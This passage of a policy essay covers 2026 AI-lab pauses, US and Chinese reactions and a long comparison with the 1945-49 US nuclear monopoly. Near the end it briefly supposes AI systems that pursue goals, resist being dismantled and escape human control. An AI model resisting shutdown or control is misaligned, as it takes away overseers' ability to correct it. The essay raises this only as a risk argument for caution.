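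Developers have a good commercial reason to prefer a common rule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Willison (2026) quotes, explains that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was complaining about government restrictions on releases, but his argument also applies to voluntary ones. Suppose a model would have four months on sale before a better rival appeared. If its developer waits two months and the rival doesn't, the developer loses half of this most profitable period. If both wait two months, the developer still gets all four months, only later.

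### What competitors have matched

Competitors have been quicker to copy Anthropic's openness to inspection than its delays. When Amodei promised in September to let in outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later called for similar steps across the industry. But as Mowshowitz complained, neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised.

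Support for actually slowing down was vaguer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing about the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that improves itself inside the laboratory.

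Amodei thinks responsible practices spread through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The method seems suited to practices a company can adopt without falling behind, such as publishing a risk report. It is unclear whether the method can also spread a delay, since Anthropic announced its own delay only at the end of November.

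On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain capability limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

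OpenAI then published its own perplexity figures, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that laboratories test on different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. The proposal came without an agreement, and eight days later OpenAI said it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that not knowing this makes pacing harder to sustain.

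The companies have therefore given up only a little of their lead for the sake of caution. Amodei, however, claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

### How Washington answered

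American leaders rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build but also insisted on staying ahead of China. Trump blamed the safety concerns on "very negative forces", according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), which quotes him in Portuguese.

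Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump estimated that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said it was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also gave the lead as a reason for not sharing more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

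This counts against the argument that a lead makes caution possible. By Trump's own estimate, the country's lead was more than long enough for Aschenbrenner's six-month pause. He instead treated the lead as something to protect, much as Qian would have predicted. He may have been exaggerating for political effect, and most published estimates of the lead are smaller. His remark to reporters also wouldn't bind the government in an emergency. The June order against Anthropic shows that his administration was willing to interrupt individual American products while refusing to slow the industry.

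### How Beijing and Chinese researchers answered

The Chinese foreign ministry did not offer to slow down either. Asked about the American debate, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. A harsher commentary in the state-run Global Times, according to Exame, accused Amodei of proposing a silent cold war over AI that would shut China out of global governance.

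Qi, writing in the same newspaper, quotes experts who see both American positions as containment. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of slowing down a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, at a research academy under China's commerce ministry, said Americans assume that others will treat them as they would treat others. Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would really slow down was too strong, since within about two months Anthropic had postponed a training run and OpenAI had paused several, though neither stopped for long.

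Chinese researchers had a more specific objection. Exame reports that Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people still building their careers cannot withstand a pause the way those who already have resources can. A general pause is a precaution for market leaders, but it threatens to shut companies that are trying to catch up out of the frontier before they can compete. Lin Junyang, Qwen's former research lead, complained that Americans were telling him to slow down just as he was trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why Americans always get to set the rules of the game and then change them.

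Zhang's point is serious for anyone designing an agreement, because a pause that freezes everybody in place also freezes the American lead. The country behind would give up its hope of catching up in exchange for safety that both sides enjoy. That trade could be worthwhile if the danger is great enough, or if the leader shares some of the benefits, as in the models where the loser gets part of the prize. Amodei offered nearly the opposite, combining pacing with controls meant to widen the American lead.

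The Chinese reaction is therefore weak evidence about whether China would follow a real American slowdown. Officials and researchers were responding to a package that included measures against them, and the American government had rejected the slowdown part of it. The three researchers were also speaking for themselves. Zhang, however, wrote his post the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was responding to earlier talk of a pause.

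Exame reports that Chinese companies were speeding up, but its examples suggest what Chinese developers do when nobody is slowing down. They do not show developers exploiting American caution. Z.ai announced on 13 September, one day after Amodei's essay, that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and would spend 60% of it on its next model and on a system that trains itself. Raising that much takes longer than a day, so the fundraising must have begun before the essay. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and ByteDance had also already submitted a paper with a five-stage plan for AI that improves its own code.

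Chinese officials were worried about safety too. In an article published on the same day, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main arena of superpower rivalry and called for robust safety frameworks and global governance. Like Amodei, he wanted his country to compete hard and to agree on limits with its rival.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

The two governments began to cooperate while both refused to slow down. Besides the hotline for AI incidents, Trump and Xi agreed at the September summit in Washington to hold a dialogue about AI in November. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

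Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Such a rule would limit how armies use AI but not how fast companies develop it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi on a broader aim, to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

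A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would start. He also said he would keep pushing for more data centres, so he does not seem to have meant a limit on compute.

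Other explanations for this change are at least as good as the companies' pauses. KJZZ mentions growing technology outages, which led Trump to replace his cyber director, and midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres. Trump may also have wanted something to announce after a trip with few concrete results. Whatever the cause, two governments that had dismissed a slowdown in September were discussing common rules in November, without the United States having paused first. That is mildly encouraging for people who prefer a joint agreement to a unilateral slowdown, though the promise had no terms, which made it easier to make.

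### Whether the followers slow down too

The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of whether an American slowdown also holds back Chinese developers who copy American models, because the American companies mostly kept selling their existing products. GPT-6 Astra remained available while OpenAI was not training its most capable models, so a rival could keep collecting its answers. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra prevented anyone from copying that model, but OpenAI released a better one within two months. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models would deprive developers who copy American models of more, if it lasts.

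A delay can also make copying harder. Anthropic spent part of its extra time protecting model weights, and plans to move more research into secure clusters to guard its algorithms. If those measures prevent even one major theft, the six-week delay could leave the company both safer and further ahead of its Chinese competitors than if it had started training in November. American rivals that develop their own methods would still have moved closer.

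Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, so a gap in American releases in October and November 2026 might show up in Chinese models around May or June 2027. Even then, its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of chip shortages or new money like Z.ai's. If Z.ai succeeds in building a system that trains itself, Chinese developers will also depend less on what American companies release.

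## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows

The American nuclear monopoly is an older case whose outcome is known, while the contest that the 2026 pauses interrupted for weeks is still undecided. For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a much clearer lead than any country has in AI.

People who favour leading in AI expect the leading country to have more choices. After 1945, American leaders seemed to have at least four choices that no other government had. They could offer to give up the bomb in return for international control, use it to win concessions, attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, or choose not to build anything more destructive.

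Speaking to the Carnegie Council (2010) about his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the historian Michael Gordin dated the monopoly from the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

### A small stockpile that few people could count

The official figures in the table come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but both series start very low and grow fastest towards the end of the monopoly.

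| Year | Bombs, official figure | Total explosive power (megatons of TNT) | Bombs, Gartner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Even these numbers overstate what the armed forces could have used at short notice. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

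Hardly anyone knew how few bombs the United States had, so for much of the period American leaders made decisions without knowing how large their advantage was. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small the stockpile was. A military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bombs under civilian control, asking in 1949 whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs".

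### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

They knew even less about how long the monopoly would last. Forecasts ranged from two years to forever, and the table gives some of the more specific ones.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Approximate year implied |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, wartime science administrators, September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years | 1948 |
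| Irving Langmuir, Nobel laureate in chemistry, autumn 1945 | Two and a half years | 1948 |
| Physicists who had worked on the bomb | About five years | 1950 |
| The military's Pincher war plan | The monopoly would probably last until 1956 | 1956 |
| General Leslie Groves, wartime head of the Manhattan Project | 20 years | 1965 |

The physicists came closest to predicting when the Soviet Union would build a bomb. Gordin explains that forecasters had only two examples: the United States had built a bomb in three and a half years, and Germany had never built one. How long the Soviet Union would take, if it succeeded at all, depended on how hard the engineering was, how good Soviet scientists were, when they had started, how much uranium they could find and how much information their spies had stolen. The West had no human spies inside the Soviet Union who could answer these questions.

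Groves had a reason for his high estimate that he could not disclose. During the war he had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium deposits. But people had barely looked for uranium before 1939, and the Soviet Union covered a sixth of the earth's land. Uranium did turn out to be the main bottleneck in the Soviet project, but it delayed the project by far less than 20 years.

By 1949 people tended to say that a Soviet bomb would take five to ten years, which Gordin calls a compromise that nobody could justify. Forecasters also rarely specified whether they were predicting a first test, a bomb that an aircraft could carry or a usable stockpile, which might be years apart.

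The forecasts mattered because they determined how urgent it seemed to use the monopoly. Suppose a monopoly has the same chance of ending each year and lasts T years on average. The chance that it survives another four years is

(1 − 1/T)⁴

This gives 81% with Groves's 20 years and 41% with the physicists' five years. Putting off a difficult decision until the next presidential term would have been reasonable for someone who believed Groves, but a serious risk for someone who believed the physicists.

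Secrecy did not prolong the monopoly by much. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. They learned a good deal about how to organise the work from the Smyth Report, the US government's history of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Spies supplied about 1,000 useful pages, including the crucial information that a plutonium bomb would need a different mechanism from the simplest uranium one. Gordin thinks the Soviet Union would not have taken much longer without the spies.

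American scientists discovered the Soviet test by filtering radioactive dust from the air over the North Pacific, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, many policymakers had been so sure of the American lead that they opposed developing a way to detect Soviet tests.

### Offering to give up the bomb

The most ambitious plan for the monopoly was to trade it for a system that would stop every country from building atomic weapons. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to design such a system.

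In their report, completed in March, they assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own every uranium mine and carry out all the work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run civilian reactors under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. In this respect the proposal resembles the joint AI projects that would ban frontier development elsewhere.

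The scheme relied partly on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists and Groves criticised this as impractical, and it has not worked since. The scheme also depended on the two main rivals working together. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it would have been enforced through transparency and shared security measures instead of immediate punishment.

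Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his tougher version of the plan, no country could veto punishment for a violation, and the punishment could include an atomic attack. He also wanted private companies to keep much of the mining and refining. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

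| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States would give up | Its bombs, at the end of the process | Its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What the Soviet Union would give up | Secrecy about its resources, at the start | The right to make bombs |
| Punishment for violations | Swift international action, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |
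| Position if the process collapsed halfway | The United States would still have its bombs and would know more about the Soviet programme | The United States would have no bombs and the Soviet Union would still have most of its secrets |

Each government had proposed an order of concessions that would protect it if the other side backed out. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium resources. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could keep making bombs for most of the process.

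The two concessions also differed in how easily each country could reverse them. A country that has dismantled a bomb can build another if it still has the knowledge and the plants, but once a rival learns where its mines and laboratories are, it cannot make that information secret again. Baruch therefore asked the weaker side to take the less reversible step first. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their main advantage before anyone could check what was happening in the Soviet Union.

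### Why control failed

Changing the order of the steps would probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe think inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, because the inspections could have shown American bombers where to strike. They cite historians who believe Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of control. He had committed himself to a bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

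Many American officials were reluctant to give up the bomb either. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and they thought it needed the bomb to protect Europe from a much larger Soviet army. They also expected to stay ahead in any arms race. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in an agreement, and both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their weapons programmes throughout the negotiations.

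Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the Security Council veto, although the veto hardly mattered. If a major power broke the agreement, the others could decide whether to go to war with it regardless of how the Council voted.

This history counts against Anthropic's expectation that a rival will negotiate more seriously with a country that is well ahead. The monopoly gave the United States something valuable to offer, but it also left Americans reluctant to give up their advantage and the Soviet Union unwilling to stop developing its own bomb while it was behind. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength in nuclear and conventional forces among the conditions that might have made a balanced bargain easier. They think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, so a smaller American lead alone would probably not have been enough.

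### Using the bomb to win concessions

Secretary of State James Byrnes at first hoped the bomb would strengthen his position in negotiations with the Soviet Union. By late 1945 he had realised it wasn't helping, which is partly why he began to support international control.

The most serious test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union, undeterred by the American monopoly, cut the road, rail and water routes to the parts of Berlin that the United States, Britain and France occupied. Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs without modification. American and British aircraft supplied the city until the Soviet Union reopened the routes in May 1949.

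The airlift explains most of this outcome, since it let the Western powers stay in Berlin without giving in or fighting their way through. The bomb may help explain why Soviet forces did not risk war by shooting down the aircraft, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid one. It had lost most of its major cities in the war with Germany, and the American military generally believed in the late 1940s that Moscow wanted to avoid fighting. American officials nevertheless concluded that a mixture of restraint and resolve in atomic diplomacy had worked in Berlin, and this belief influenced later decisions by Truman and Eisenhower.

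American planners also doubted that the bomb could win a war. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe. An American threat to start such a war over access to Berlin would have been hard to believe.

The Berlin crisis suggests that even a complete nuclear monopoly can fail to prevent a limited challenge when the country holding it would suffer badly from carrying out its threat. The crisis is weaker evidence about larger attacks, because it does not show whether Stalin would have tried something more ambitious if the United States had had no bombs.

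### Attacking before the monopoly ended

Some Americans and Britons, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, thought the United States should use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1947 the political writer James Burnham called for subversion, followed by air strikes if necessary. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

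The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for global peace. According to someone who heard him speak, he went further, arguing that two nuclear powers would eventually fight a war worse than either world war, and that only an American attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb could prevent it.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why this did not happen:

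- The American public was tired of war, and some officials thought a surprise attack was against American principles.
- Planners did not know where many of the Soviet facilities were, and did not have enough bombs or bombers ready to be confident of destroying them.
- A limited strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet Union occupied Europe for at least a year. Rough estimates put the deaths in the millions for the Soviet Union, and in the hundreds of thousands or more for America's allies.
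- Many officials thought alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without a war.
- The same officials often believed they had plenty of time.

The American monopoly gives some reason to doubt that a leader will use its advantage at the right moment. The people with the power to order an attack saw little urgency because they expected the monopoly to last a long time. Open discussion of preventive war became noticeable in Congress only in early 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. By then the United States had many more bombs than in 1946, but it could no longer stop the Soviet Union from learning how to build one.

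Zaidi and Dafoe think that a strike would have become more realistic if officials had known more about the Soviet programme and been more alarmed by it. Better intelligence might therefore have made the monopoly more dangerous. It is also far from clear that the United States lost anything by not attacking. Russell's argument assumed that a nuclear war between the superpowers was almost certain, but none has happened. Someone who thinks the world was lucky can still defend Russell's reasoning, but would have to weigh a war that might have happened against one that the United States would have started on purpose.

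### Holding back from the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and in theory its power has no limit. American scientists had discussed building one since 1942. During the monopoly the United States made no all-out attempt to build one, but it kept producing and improving fission bombs.

The debate over the hydrogen bomb became much more intense after the Soviet test. Gordin says most scientists who took part opposed the new weapon, but that the test gave its supporters a strong argument. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted more aggressive policies for years. They could now argue that the Soviet Union had taken a nuclear step and the United States had to take a larger one. At the end of January 1950, five months after the test, Truman announced a crash programme to build the bomb.

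The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weaker device that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb. The American stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to 18,638 in 1960 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

The monopoly offers some support for seeking a lead, because it suggests that a large enough lead can make restraint politically easier. While the United States was the only nuclear power, advocates of the hydrogen bomb could not point to a rival programme, and they did not get the crash programme they wanted. But the restraint ended almost as soon as the monopoly did, even though the United States had well over a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had exploded its only one. Qian's observation that Americans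 never feel far enough ahead of China to slow down would also have applied to the Soviet Union in 1950.

Gordin thinks the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had continued to hold back, in which case American restraint alone would mainly have changed who had it first. A mutual agreement not to build one could have done more, but it would have had to overcome the same distrust that defeated the Baruch Plan.

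### Too weak, wasted or quietly useful

Historians still disagree about how valuable the monopoly was. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the leading theories and histories have not fully explained important American choices about nuclear weapons.

There is good evidence that the monopoly was too weak to use in its first three years. With 13 bombs, few aircraft ready to deliver them and little idea where to aim them, the United States could not have dictated terms to a country the size of the Soviet Union. The argument is less convincing for 1949, when the United States had more than ten times as many bombs, though it still had trouble finding targets and protecting Europe.

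Other writers suspect that the United States missed its chance. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester asks why Washington did not use its position to stop others from getting the bomb. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), Marc Trachtenberg examines how the shifting nuclear balance affected American strategy after 1949. The phrase fits the monopoly, which lost value over time whether or not anyone used it. Not using it was not necessarily a mistake, because a government can sensibly let an option expire if every way of using it would make things worse.

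A third view is that the monopoly deterred a major war. The best evidence comes from what happened when it ended. According to Gordin, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin whether he could now invade the South, since a Soviet bomb had removed the risk of American nuclear retaliation. Stalin agreed, although he knew he had no bombs left. Gordin finds a lot of evidence that the Soviet test was a major reason for the attack, but cautions that this remains unclear without the North Korean archives. If he is right, fear of the American monopoly had been holding the attack back, and that fear faded because Kim believed the military balance had changed, although it hardly had.

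The historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb much and thought he could offset it with larger conventional forces. He may have been hiding his fear, and he took care to avoid a direct war with the United States. A few bombs could have made him more careful about starting a world war without giving the Americans any control over Poland or Berlin.

#### Whether earlier sharing could have prevented the arms race

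In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready and to begin discussing international control, because he thought an arms race would otherwise follow. Churchill considered him a security risk, and Roosevelt did nothing. In September 1945, after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed approaching the Soviet Union about an agreement, but so vaguely that some of his colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

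Bohr's timing had advantages. An approach before Hiroshima would have come while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies, and before quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran had destroyed most of the remaining trust. It would also have come before the use of the bomb made the Soviet government speed up its own project.

Even so, earlier sharing probably wouldn't have prevented the race. The Soviet Union had begun work on a bomb in 1940 and again in 1943, so it was not reacting only to Hiroshima or to later American secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Stalin treated scientific exchange as a way to extract information. They also mention one historian's speculation that his successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945. Much less is known about Soviet thinking than American thinking, so the judgment about earlier sharing is less certain than it may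 seem.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Writers on AI draw different lessons from the Baruch Plan. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively concludes that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted, is an example of such partial enforcement.

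The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* presents the failure as a sign that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. It calls giving up such power in arms control "largely symbolic", but in 1946 the sacrifice would have been substantial. Soviet leaders had practical reasons to fear that inspectors would help an American attack, and American leaders feared losing their main defence of Europe. An AI agreement would have to address such fears as well as national pride.

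Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study partly to help people think about AI, but they warn that the nuclear case is a single example and list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Four of these differences affect how much we can learn from the monopoly about a lead in AI.

#### Private developers

Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Truman could offer to give up America's bombs because his government owned them, and no American company was a few weeks away from building its own. A president who wanted to trade away an American lead in AI would first need the power to make competing private companies comply. A national lead in AI is therefore less useful for bargaining than the nuclear monopoly, which was itself not enough to secure an agreement.

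#### Software that can be copied

The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after its spies delivered the American plans. Gordin notes that none of the stolen documents included the required size of the factories, and that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, had his scientists repeatedly check the stolen information in case it was false. Using stolen model weights would require no such work, so an AI lead could disappear much faster than the American monopoly did.

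AI would also be harder to inspect, because software is more difficult to track than uranium and large plants, and controlling it would disrupt more of the economy.

#### An uncertain finish line

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and once American scientists had analysed the dust from the Soviet test, they could be fairly sure that the monopoly was over. No comparable event would show a government that its rival had caught up in AI. People who forecast AGI also often mean different things by it, as forecasters of the Soviet bomb did.

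The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country is sure it can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off. Aschenbrenner could fairly object that 13 bombs are a poor guide to what a leader could do with superintelligence, since the bombs could not design better weapons or run factories. But if the value of AI does not level off, neither country may ever feel safe enough to stop racing, and a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has more reason to attack first than Stalin had.

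#### A danger from the technology itself

In the 1940s the main danger was that a government would decide to use the bomb. Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, but they do not pursue goals or resist being dismantled. American leaders therefore did not need to use their lead for the kind of safety research that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to make time for, so the monopoly cannot show whether a leader in AI would use its lead that way.

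A country that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason to slow down even if no rival could ever catch up. The United States had no such reason in 1946, so its reluctance to hold back is weaker evidence about AI than about weapons. On the other hand, everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. The danger of losing control of AI is much more theoretical, so governments that would not give up atomic weapons may be even slower to act on it.
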